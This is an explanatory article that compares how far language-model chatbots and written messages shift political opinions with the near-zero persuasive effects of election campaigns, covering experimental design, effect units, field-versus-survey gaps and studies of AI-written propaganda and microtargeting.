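# How far language models change political minds, measured against the near-zero effects of campaigns

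## What a persuasion experiment measures

Political persuasion is the attempt to change what people think of a policy, a party or a candidate. Social scientists have studied it with experiments for decades. Since 2023, many experiments have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A researcher instructs the model to argue for a position, lets people read its message or talk with it, and then asks for their opinion.

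Conversations with language models seem to change political opinions far more than election campaigns do. Part of that difference is real, but part arises because researchers measured different outcomes, in different units, among people who encountered the persuasion in different circumstances. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults talk with models for nine minutes on average, and the strongest models moved opinion by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled dozens of experiments on real American campaigns and estimated that advertising and contact such as mail, phone calls and door-knocking had zero effect on people's choice of candidate.

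### Random assignment and the control group

The effect of a conversation on a person's opinion is the difference between the answer they give after it and the answer they would have given without it. Comparing their answers before and after the conversation is not enough to measure this, because the news may have changed their opinion in the meantime, or they may have thought harder the second time. In the notation of EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and governance, person *i* has two potential opinions, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because the person either receives the treatment or does not.

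Researchers can, however, estimate the average effect over many people. If they decide by lot who talks with the persuasive chatbot and who goes into a control group, the two groups will on average be alike in party, age, interest in politics and everything else, including traits nobody thought to ask about. Both groups are also exposed to the same news. The persuasive effect is then the difference in average opinion between the groups after treatment, which is how Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues define it. Chance still leaves small differences between groups, so researchers report a margin of error with each estimate, and they need a large study to detect a small effect.

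An average effect doesn't show how the change was spread across people. A ten-point effect may mean that everybody moved ten points, or that one person in five moved fifty and the rest didn't move.

### Survey experiments and field experiments

Most of the evidence on chatbots comes from survey experiments, in which people are paid to read or converse within a questionnaire. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) describe a typical set-up in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They recruited participants through Prolific, which supplies paid respondents. Some talked with a chatbot that argued for or against a policy, while a control group watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. Nobody could move on in the first 30 seconds, and the questionnaire ended the conversation after 500 seconds. Participants answered the opinion questions immediately afterwards.

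A field experiment tests persuasion on people in their ordinary lives. A campaign randomly chooses which voters get a leaflet or a visit, and the researcher later finds out how both groups voted or what they think. Many people throw the leaflets away without reading them.

Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, tested how much the setting alone matters by using the same newspaper stories in both kinds of experiment. They drew 12,000 registered voters from around Tallahassee, Florida, and randomly split them into two equal groups. In the field experiment, they arranged a free month of the local Sunday paper for half the group, then mailed a questionnaire to everyone in it. They offered people in the other group $30 to come to a university computer room, where a randomly chosen part of those who came read the main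 political stories from the same papers and answered the same questions. The effects were significantly larger in the computer room.

Jerit and colleagues point to three features of laboratory experiments that could inflate an effect, and the usual chatbot study has all three. Participants can hardly avoid the message. They know they are being studied, which makes them attentive and perhaps obliging. They also answer questions within minutes of the message, whereas in field experiments days or weeks pass first. The shorter delay seems to explain some of the difference between laboratory and field results, since that difference narrowed when the delays were more similar.

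Survey experiments have the same problem even when their participants are representative of the whole country. In 2007 the trustees of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, warned that its fund was running out of money. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, presented the same facts in a survey experiment and compared the result with public opinion before and after the real announcement. They did the same for the announcement of a new citizenship test. In the survey experiments, the facts increased people's knowledge and shifted their attitudes. The real announcements had no discernible effect on the public at large. Effects appeared only among people likely to have seen the news coverage, and these were smaller than in the survey experiments and sometimes in the opposite direction.

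None of this gives a fixed discount to apply to a survey result. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if people saw it as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. These are informed guesses about advertisements, not chatbots, and the wide range mostly indicates how little anyone has measured this.

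Chen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller between receiving a message and accepting it. A person has to receive a message before accepting it. Survey experiments ensure that participants receive the message, then measure whether they accept it. In a field experiment, people may not receive the message, and those who do may not accept it.

### Scale points, standard deviations and shares of people

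An effect of "ten points" can mean at least two different things. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 and reported differences in the average as "percentage points", as many papers do. These are distances along a scale, so "scale points" is a plainer name. Kalla and Broockman report percentage points of vote share, where an effect of one point means that one voter in a hundred chose a different candidate. Some of the campaign studies they pooled had scored a vote for the opponent as −1 instead of 0, which doubles every effect, so Kalla and Broockman rescored them before averaging.

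A third unit, the standard deviation (SD), allows comparison between studies that use different scales, such as a five-point scale and a hundred-point scale. The SD measures how widely opinions spread around their average, and an SD effect is the effect divided by that spread. The same movement therefore gives a larger SD effect in a sample whose members agree more with one another. A change of ten scale points is 0.33 SD where the spread is 30 and 0.5 SD where it is 20.

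An invented example shows how the three measures relate. Suppose opinion on a policy follows a normal distribution with a mean of 45 and an SD of 30 on the 0–100 scale, and everyone above 50 counts as a supporter. This is an idealisation, since about a tenth of the curve would fall outside the scale. The cutoff is 5 points, or 0.17 SD, above the mean, so 43.4 percent of people are supporters. If persuasion moves everyone up by 10 points, the mean rises to 55, the cutoff is 0.17 SD below it, and supporters become a majority, at 56.6 percent. The effect is 10 scale points, or 0.33 SD, or about 13 percentage points of support.

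The 13 percent figure depends on many people starting just below the middle. If the public were instead split into two camps, with 55 percent clustered around 20 and 45 percent around 80 (an SD of 10 within each camp), the same ten-point shift would move only about 1 percent of people across the middle. Both publics have a similar average and overall spread, so a paper that reported only scale points or SDs would give nearly the same numbers for each.

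Conversion rates vary in the same way in real studies. In an experiment on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot moved an index of three questions by 0.36 on a five-point scale, or about 9 points out of 100, since a five-point scale has four steps. Support for the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points, much as in the invented example. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report that a conversation about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, had an effect of 0.36 SD. This was 0.49 on their five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100. When they treated one of their questions as a ballot proposal, the shift was 21 percentage points.

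If attitudes followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 SD could produce a shift of at most 14 percentage points, less than the 21 in this study. The excess probably comes from the coarse scale, the use of one question out of three, and the decision to count neutral answers as votes against, which turned a supporter who moved one step to "neutral" into a lost vote. Velez and colleagues are open about the coding and call the exercise hypothetical. But comparing the 21 from this study with a 10 from another would make the first chatbot seem twice as persuasive, when most of the difference comes from the unit.

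Even when units are converted properly, a change in opinion is not a change in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to persuade people to sign real petitions, and raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. They found no evidence of a correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behaviour. A large change in opinion on a policy is therefore weak evidence of a large change in what people will do about it, and weaker still as evidence of which candidate they will vote for, the outcome measured in the campaign experiments.

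### People assigned to persuasion and people it reached

In field experiments, many people assigned to receive a persuasive message never receive it. Researchers can therefore legitimately report the result in two ways, and one estimate can be several times as large as the other.

Take another invented case. A campaign draws 2,000 voters, sends canvassers to 1,000 of them and leaves the others alone. Only 250 open the door. Afterwards average opinion stands at 46 in the group that canvassers tried to visit and at 45 in the other. The intent-to-treat effect is the plain difference between the groups as assigned, 1 scale point, with the 750 closed doors included. The complier effect is the effect on those who heard the canvasser because the lot fell on them. If a closed door changes nobody's mind, the 250 must have produced the whole difference, and each moved by 4 points on average:

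complier effect = intent-to-treat effect ÷ share reached because of assignment = 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4

Comparing the 250 directly with everyone else would be misleading, because people who are at home and willing to talk to a stranger differ from those who are not, and random assignment did not determine who opened the door. The division avoids this problem but requires assumptions, which EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* sets out. Assignment must have no effect on people whom the treatment does not reach. If some of the control group receive the treatment anyway, there must also be nobody who would take it only when assigned to the control group. The result applies only to compliers, so it does not show how people who did not open the door would have responded.

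In an eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot slipped arguments about basic income into some participants' everyday conversations. The intent-to-treat effect was 0.034 SD. Assignment to this group raised the share of people who encountered at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the intent-to-treat effect by 0.51 gives a complier effect of 0.068 SD and roughly doubles the margin of error. If missed encounters alone explained the weak result, the complier effect should have been close to the 0.36 SD effect of the single open conversation, but it was only about a fifth of that.

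In the usual survey experiment, the effect of being assigned to a conversation is close to the effect of having one, because almost everyone assigned to a conversation has one. The two can differ much more in campaign experiments, where voters may throw away the leaflet or not open the door. But unreached voters can't explain much of the near-zero effect Kalla and Broockman found, because the two researchers used complier effects (the effects on people actually reached) wherever the original studies allowed it. In their own canvassing experiments, someone had spoken to the voter face to face.

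### From a study to a population

Four quantities link the result of an experiment to a change in the opinion of a whole public: how many people the persuasion reaches, how far each of them moves, how much of the movement survives until it matters, and how much of it opposing persuasion cancels. As a rough approximation they multiply:

change in average opinion = share reached × movement per person reached × surviving share × (1 − share cancelled)

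In an invented case where persuasion reaches 20 percent of the public and moves them by 10 scale points, 40 percent of that effect lasts, and half of what lasts is cancelled, the public's average moves by 0.2 × 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 scale points. In the bell-curve public of the earlier example, that would raise support for the policy by about half a percentage point, compared with 13 percentage points for the immediate effect on the people in the study.

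The formula should not be applied to an intent-to-treat effect, which already includes the people whom the persuasion missed. Multiplying that effect by the share reached counts them twice. "Reached" must also mean the same thing in the field as it did in the study. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote the chatbot two messages or more. A campaign might report 8,253 as its reach, but the effect of a conversation applies to a number closer to 73. The factors in the formula are also not independent, since people who volunteer to talk politics with a machine may be easier or harder to persuade than people who do it for pay.

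These experiments are least able to measure how much opposing campaigns cancel each other out. Kalla and Broockman explain that an opposing campaign does not know which voters a researcher has assigned to which group, so any reply it makes reaches both groups alike and drops out of the difference between them. This helped their study, because it meant that rival advertising could not explain their estimate of zero. For chatbot studies it is a limitation, because an experiment with one persuader estimates what that side would gain if its opponents did not respond. Two sides with equally good chatbots could each move the people they talk to by ten points in opposite directions without changing the average.

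## Why campaigns appear to persuade almost nobody

The idea that campaigns change few votes is about as old as survey research on elections. During the 1940 presidential race, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed the same residents of Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly over several months to see how they decided. Few switched parties. The campaign mostly strengthened existing preferences or brought waverers back to the party their background would have predicted. In 1960 Joseph Klapper reviewed the wider research on mass media and concluded that the media reinforce opinions much more often than they convert people. Scholars came to call this view "minimal effects".

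But Lazarsfeld had no control group, so he couldn't tell how many of the people who switched would have done so without a campaign. Two strong campaigns might also have cancelled each other out. Kalla and Broockman found that nearly every recent review of the field rejected the view that campaigns persuade few people, but that most of the evidence against it came from studies without random assignment, from primaries (where voters choose a party's candidate) or from contact long before election day. Scholars still disagree. In a review of persuasion research, the political scientist James Druckman quotes one study's conclusion that campaigns "are persuasive" and another's that sizable effects "seem very unlikely".

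### Forty-nine field experiments

Kalla and Broockman gathered all forty public studies they could find that credibly estimated how real campaign contact affects candidate choice. Most were randomized experiments. In general elections, the average effect of contact within two months of election day was 0.13 percentage points of vote share, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess is that this contact persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate consistent with the data is one in 175.

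Only two of the 29 estimates behind that average were statistically significant, and the estimates varied no more than expected by chance. In experiments that randomized whole precincts and used official vote counts instead of surveys, the average effect was −0.02 points. Kalla and Broockman also heard of at least five more experiments with null results that nobody had written up.

The evidence was weakest for face-to-face conversations and phone calls, which researchers expected to work best because they do most to raise turnout. Eight existing studies of such contact found an average effect of −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7, which was too imprecise to reliably distinguish a modest success from a backlash. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine more studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a canvassing organization affiliated with the main American labour federation. Seven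 were randomized experiments, and the other two compared changes over time between voters the canvassers had reached and those they had not.

In the experiments, the organization first recruited voters by mail to an online survey with dozens of questions, most of them unrelated to the canvass. Canvassers visited weeks later. They began every conversation the same way and turned to either the persuasive script or an unrelated one only after identifying the voter, so the researchers could compare two groups of people who had all opened the door. Canvassers using the persuasive script asked voters which issue mattered most to them and whom they planned to vote for, presented the organization as independent of both parties, and then went through the candidates' records on the economy.

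Near the 2016 election, these conversations had an average effect of −0.005 SD, with a standard error of 0.020. In an evenly divided race, 0.02 SD is one percentage point, so the estimate is a quarter of a point in the wrong direction, give or take two points. Combining the new studies with earlier ones, Kalla and Broockman estimated the effect of personal contact at 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66) and that of mail, advertising and other impersonal contact at 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83).

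Incompetent canvassing is an unlikely explanation, because the same organization had done well elsewhere. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, its canvass raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In North Carolina in 2016, its canvassers increased turnout by nearly 2 points, more than such visits usually do.

### Early contact and carefully chosen voters

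Kalla and Broockman found two circumstances in which contact did seem to change votes in general elections. One was when contact came many months before the election and researchers measured the effect right away. In four studies, they could follow what happened next. The figures below are percentage points of support.

| Race and type of contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured at once |
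|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio Senate seat, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislature, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

In every case the early gain had shrunk or vanished by the later survey, and in the three races where the contact was repeated closer to the election, the repeat had no detectable effect. The later estimates are imprecise, with margins of roughly three to seven points either way, so the pattern across the four studies is better evidence than any single row. The table also leaves out early contact that had no initial effect. The canvass that moved Ohio's Senate race in August had no immediate effect on the presidential race there, and an earlier canvass in May and June had none on the Senate race. Some shrinkage is expected when researchers follow up effects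 that looked large at first, because luck helps to make a first measurement large. Across all studies of early contact, the immediate effect averaged 2.1 points, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.2 to 4.5).

The other circumstance was when a campaign put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters and its opponent held an unusually unpopular position. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and found many who supported abortion rights without realising that their Republican senator did not consistently do so. It mailed the correction only to respondents who had said they were pro-choice. The mailing corrected their beliefs and raised support for the senator's challenger by 3.9 points (1.2 to 6.6).

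In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters moved towards the Democrat and white voters moved away. The canvassers' organization had not predicted this and learned of it only from the experiment, after which it took many white voters off its list. In Ohio it likewise concentrated on voters its own experiment had identified as responsive, and support for its presidential candidate rose by about 2.8 points, though this estimate comes from a non-randomized comparison.

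*What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a short guide for campaigns by Kalla and Broockman, puts the gain from this kind of targeting at 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. The guide gives no margin of error for that figure, and in the journal article Kalla and Broockman warn that both exceptions could be statistical flukes. Simpler ways of finding persuadable voters did not work. In their canvassing studies, the average effect among people who called themselves independents or only leaned towards a party was −0.1 points, with an interval of about five points on each side, according to the online appendix.

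### Advertisements that people had to watch

Leaflets and canvassers have to compete for attention. Researchers can remove that obstacle by showing campaign advertisements inside a survey, under nearly the same conditions as a chatbot in the usual study. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, did this during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they randomly assigned a nationally representative sample to watch either current campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. They tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 experiments.

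The advertisements moved opinion of the candidate they targeted by an average of 0.049 on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points out of 100. The effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error just as large, so it was not distinguishable from zero. Inattention explains little of why the effects were so small. According to *Errata*, a list of corrections to the paper, between 91 and 96 percent of the people shown a campaign advertisement reported seeing one.

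A small average can hide large effects in different directions, as it did with the North Carolina flyers. Coppock and colleagues looked for such effects and found little sign of them. Attack advertisements did about as well as positive ones, and advertisements from outside groups did about as well as those from candidates. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded similarly, as did people in contested and safe states. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 0.07 on the five-point favourability scale. An advertisement two standard deviations better than average would shift favourability by about 0.19, or just under 5 points out of 100, roughly half of what the strongest models achieved on policy questions in Britain. On vote choice, the estimated standard deviation was 2 percentage points, which would be enough to decide an election, but the statistical test could not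 rule out that all the advertisements were equally effective.

A much larger collection of experiments gives more precise estimates. For *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) obtained the complete archive of candidate advertisements that American campaigns had tested through the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. It held 146 experiments on 617 advertisements, with more than 500,000 respondents. Because the archive was complete, neither the campaigns nor the researchers could have left out advertisements that failed to persuade. All the advertisements supported Democrats or attacked Republicans.

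Respondents rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate from 0 to 10, and Hewitt and colleagues stretched the answers to a 100-point scale. The average advertisement moved this rating as follows:

| Elections | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Spread of true effects (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly congressional and state races | 2.3 | 1.6 to 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.5 |
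| 2020, presidency | 0.8 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.3 |

Converting the ratings into votes gave similar results. The 2018 figure is the least reliable of the three, because people in that year's control groups skipped questions or answered "no opinion" more often than people who saw an advertisement.

These are immediate effects on people who had agreed to take a survey, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in the field. Even the survey effects are a fraction of what chatbots achieve in similar settings, so the setting cannot explain the whole gap between campaigns and chatbots. Much of the rest must come from the persuader or the topic, since it is harder to change minds about a presidential candidate than about an unfamiliar policy.

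### Party loyalty, prior information and inattention

John Zaller set out the distinction between receiving and accepting a message in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). On that account, the chance that a message changes somebody's mind is

chance of change = chance of receiving it × chance of accepting it once received

The more likely people are to receive a campaign's messages, the less likely they tend to be to accept them. People who follow politics closely receive most messages, but they also know enough to recognise and reject the ones that conflict with their views. People who ignore politics would accept more, but few messages reach them. In an invented example, an inattentive voter who receives 10 percent of all messages and accepts 50 percent of those is persuaded by 5 percent of the total. A close follower who receives 90 percent and accepts 5 percent of those is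 persuaded by 4.5 percent. Somebody in between, who receives 50 percent and accepts 30 percent of those, is persuaded by 15 percent. A campaign has most to gain from this middle group, but most of its messages fail even there.

Mail and advertising show weak results partly because some voters never receive the messages. This explains less of the canvassing result, since those voters had met a canvasser, although it is less certain how much they took in. In an election-day survey reported in Kalla and Broockman's appendix, only 38 percent of the people Working America had canvassed recalled any in-person campaign contact, compared with 24 percent of those it had not canvassed. Some may have forgotten the visit or not thought of it as campaigning.

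It is hard to get voters to accept a campaign's message in a general election because the ballot names each candidate's party. Someone who usually votes Republican already has a good reason to choose the Republican, and a leaflet has to outweigh it. Campaigns could once do this more easily because many voters agreed with one party on the economy and the other on race or abortion. Such cross-pressured voters have become rarer as Americans' policy opinions have lined up with their party. For most people, learning more about the candidates' positions only confirms the choice that the party label suggests. The Oregon mailing worked because its senders found people for whom the candidates' positions did not simply confirm that choice.

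A message can also work without telling people anything new, by reminding them of one consideration. A voter who has just heard about hospital closures may judge the candidates on health care for the next few days. Kalla and Broockman argue that this works early in a race, when voters are hearing little else, and stops working once the news and both campaigns have brought up every consideration many times. That would explain why campaigns can persuade voters early in a race but not late in it.

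These explanations leave open whether voters resist persuasion because they are loyal or because they are informed. A loyal partisan might refuse to believe anything good about the other side, while a well-informed voter might believe the message and still not change their mind, since it adds little to what they already know. Suppose, for illustration, that voters judge a candidate by averaging everything they have heard, and that two voters equally believe a new message that would, on its own, lead them to rate the candidate 90 out of 100. If the first voter has already heard four things averaging 40, their rating rises to 50. If the second has heard ninety-nine things with the same average, their rating rises only to 40.5.

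Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, used the 2020 presidential election to test whether voters are hard to persuade mainly because of loyalty or because of what they already know about the candidates. After four years of Donald Trump's presidency, voters knew much more about him than about Joe Biden. Messages about either man should have failed if loyalty were the main obstacle, but messages about Biden should have worked better if it were prior information. Four survey experiments tested 291 messages on a total of 113,742 people.

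In the interview *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters* (2022), Kalla told the political scientist Matt Grossmann that messages about Biden moved the margin between the candidates by about four points, and messages about Trump by about one and a half. Each switched vote changes the margin by two votes, so a four-point change in margin is about two points of vote share. Praise for Biden won over some Republicans, including strong ones, which the loyalty account does not predict. Specific messages also worked better than vague ones. One of the most effective described Biden's part in containing Ebola as vice president, while many real attacks on Trump in that period called him a danger to democracy without saying how.

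The experiment is good evidence that information matters, but it compares only two men, who differed in many ways besides how well voters knew them. Kalla raised the same concern with Grossmann, and also warned against treating the effect sizes as predictions for a real campaign. The result also doesn't show that party is unimportant. A party label is itself information, and voters can learn more about a candidate from it than they used to, because the politicians within each party have become more alike.

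If the information account is right, chatbots should be most persuasive where people know little, because they can produce many specific facts on request. They should have much less effect on views of a candidate whom everyone has watched for years.

### A true zero or a small effect

Kalla and Broockman's "zero" is a best estimate, and the interval around it includes an effect of half a percentage point. The advertising studies suggest that the true effect is small and positive, at least for people who see the advertisement. Coppock and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.7 points on presidential votes but could not distinguish it from zero. Hewitt and colleagues estimated a similar effect, 0.8 points, and could distinguish it from zero because they had data from some 300,000 people on the presidential race alone.

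A rough calculation also reconciles the survey and field results. The median guess in the poll mentioned earlier was that an online advertisement keeps 14 percent of its survey effect in the field. At that rate, a survey effect of 0.8 points shrinks to 0.11, close to Kalla and Broockman's average of 0.13. The match may be luck, since the 14 percent is a guess and Kalla and Broockman's average comes largely from mail and canvassing, but it shows that a real effect in a survey can become too small to detect in the field.

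Effects of this size can settle a close race. One of the Pennsylvania legislative districts in Kalla and Broockman's collection was decided by 28 votes. At a rate of one voter in 800, a campaign that reached 12,000 people there would convert 15, shifting the margin by 30 because each conversion also takes a vote from the opponent. For larger races, Hewitt and colleagues use an earlier estimate that television advertising gains one net vote for about $200, so a $5 million budget would yield 25,000 votes. Based on their archive, an advertisement one standard deviation above average is probably about 50 percent more effective. Choosing it would add about 12,500 votes, if the differences between advertisements shrink in the field by the same proportion as their average effect.

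It is hard to predict which advertisement will work better. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts predicted success, and found that what helped in one set of elections often did nothing in the next. Campaigns therefore have to test their advertisements. In the simulations, a Senate campaign did best by spending 10 to 13 percent of its media budget on testing. This favours campaigns with enough money to run the most successful advertisements widely.

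Nearly all this research measures the effect of one more contact or advertisement in a campaign already under way. Many effects too small to detect individually might add up to a meaningful one. Coppock and colleagues found advertisements no less effective in contested states, where people see far more of them, which is some reason to think the effects do add up. But Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that digital advertisements shown more than 1.1 million times in randomly chosen precincts had only a small effect on actual vote share.

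Very few experiments have randomized an entire campaign. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied a campaign that spent $8.9 million over eight months of 2020 showing social media advertisements against Trump and for Biden to people in five contested states. They found no average effect on turnout, but they didn't measure whether the advertisements changed anyone's choice of candidate.

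### Elections and questions outside the baseline

The minimal-effects baseline applies specifically to Americans choosing between a Democrat and a Republican in the last two months before a general election, after one extra contact from a campaign. The evidence is best for mail and canvassing and more limited for television and digital advertising, where much of the money goes. Most of the evidence also comes from a period of strong partisanship. Kalla and Broockman suggest that voters may have been easier to persuade in earlier decades, when Americans disliked the other party less.

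The finding that campaigns have near-zero persuasive effects does not extend to everything a campaign does. Candidates can change their positions or attract news coverage, and canvassers can get supporters to the polls. In 2016, Working America would probably have gained more votes by mobilizing supporters than by trying to convert opponents.

Campaign contact has larger effects when voters can't rely on party labels. On ballot measures, where voters decide a policy directly, Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.2 percentage points (1.4 to 5.0), although about half of the estimates came from a single project's mailings. In primaries, the average was 4.5 points. They describe both as clear effects, but the primary average is based on seven estimates that vary widely, and its interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4. The Philadelphia canvass is stronger evidence that campaign contact can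 change votes in a primary.

The baseline also doesn't cover factual beliefs or opinions on policies that people have barely thought about. People can change either without giving up their party. Even in field experiments, the Oregon mailing corrected what voters believed about their senator, and deep canvassing, which uses long doorstep conversations about prejudice, has changed attitudes.

Most of the experiments test chatbots that argue about a policy. For these, the 3.2-point effect from ballot measures is a fairer field benchmark than the near-zero effect on candidate choice. For chatbots that argue for a presidential candidate, the closest match is the 0.8-point effect from the Swayable archive, which, like the chatbot effects, was measured in a survey minutes after people saw the message.

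## Messages written by language models

The first experiments on persuasion by language models used static messages, fixed texts that people read but cannot answer. A static message resembles a leaflet or an opinion article, so researchers could give some people a text written by a model and others one of similar length written by a person, and compare the effects. The models in the earliest studies are now several generations old.

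### Early models against human writers

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared propaganda written by GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, with six short articles that journalists and researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three new versions. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults said whether they agreed with the articles' main claims, one of which was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Each person read articles on two of the six topics, and their answers on the other four served as the control.

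Among people who read no article, 24.4 percent agreed with the propaganda's claims. Agreement was 47.4 percent among those who read the original articles and 43.5 percent among those who read GPT-3's versions. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles never made the intended claim, and excluding them raised agreement to 45.6 percent, which was no longer distinguishable from the result for the original articles. When Goldstein and colleagues also improved the English in GPT-3's instructions and kept only its best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 percent. That last figure overstates how persuasive GPT-3 was, because they chose the best articles using the same answers they then averaged, and some of those articles will have ranked first by luck.

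The gains of 19 and 23 points are percentages of people rather than points on a scale, and they concern obscure facts, so comparing them with the much smaller campaign effects can mislead. Few Americans can have had a firm view on Saudi money for the wall before reading about it in an article.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in late 2022 on 4,829 Americans, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message of roughly 200 words and rated the policy again. The control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. The models' messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points (1.9 to 5.3) and for a ban on assault weapons by 1.8 (0.7 to 2.9). Across four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental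 leave, the effect was 3.2 points (2.3 to 4.0).

In the first two experiments, some participants read messages by ordinary people recruited online. The messages on the smoking ban, whose writers had competed for a $100 bonus, raised support by 3.4 points, and those on the weapons ban raised it by 2.4 points. The models did slightly better on one topic and slightly worse on the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the weapons experiment, 94.4 percent of those who read a model's message thought a human had written it, compared with 94.7 percent of those who read a human's message. Participants rated the writer of a model's message as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the writer of a human message as the more vivid storyteller.

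An exploratory analysis of the same two experiments suggests that party allegiance limited the effect of the models' messages much as it limits the effect of campaigns. Strong Democrats moved about 5 points more than strong Republicans in response to the models' messages, which implies that strong Republicans hardly moved. For the human messages, the gap was about 4 points.

Neither study compared language models with strong human writing. The writers in Bai and colleagues' experiments were amateurs. The propagandists' articles contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 38.7 percent of readers found them trustworthy. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the newer GPT-4 against persuasion experts on polarized American issues, with 4,955 participants. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as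 the experts overall and more persuasive on some issues.

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) also found that models and people were about equally persuasive. It pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared the two directly. The average difference was 0.02 SD, which was not significant and equals about half a point on a 100-point scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 30. But results varied between the studies much more than chance would explain, and five of the twelve estimates came from conversations, so the average is only a rough guide to the effect of political texts. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a wider meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, covering 121 experiments on artificial and human communicators. It found no difference in their influence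 on attitudes or behaviour, although the artificial communicators did less to change people's intentions.

### Messages tailored to the reader

A model can write a different text for every reader, which no campaign could afford to do by hand. Two papers published in 2024 tested whether this makes the texts more persuasive and reached different conclusions.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked 8,587 Americans for details such as their age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words on the spot. Some participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes. Others read a message tailored to false attributes, or one written to persuade people in general. The control group read nothing. The study measured effects in scale points.

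| Issue | Untailored | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, tailored messages did slightly worse than untailored ones, but the difference could be due to chance. On China and NATO, the untailored message did significantly better. Giving GPT-4 more details about the reader made no detectable difference. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4's picture of what, say, an older Republican woman believes may have been inaccurate or stereotyped. They tested no human-written messages, so their experiment doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with a person.

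Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, concluded that tailoring works. They matched messages to openness to experience, a personality trait that reflects appetite for new things. In two studies, 440 and 804 British participants rated how persuasive they found ten real political advertisements from Facebook, and gave higher ratings to those that suited their personality. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT (running on GPT-3.5 at the time) rewrite advertisements for people high or low in openness, and about 800 people rated each model's versions. Matching raised the ratings of ChatGPT's versions less than half as much as those of the real advertisements, and its effect on GPT-3's versions just missed statistical significance.

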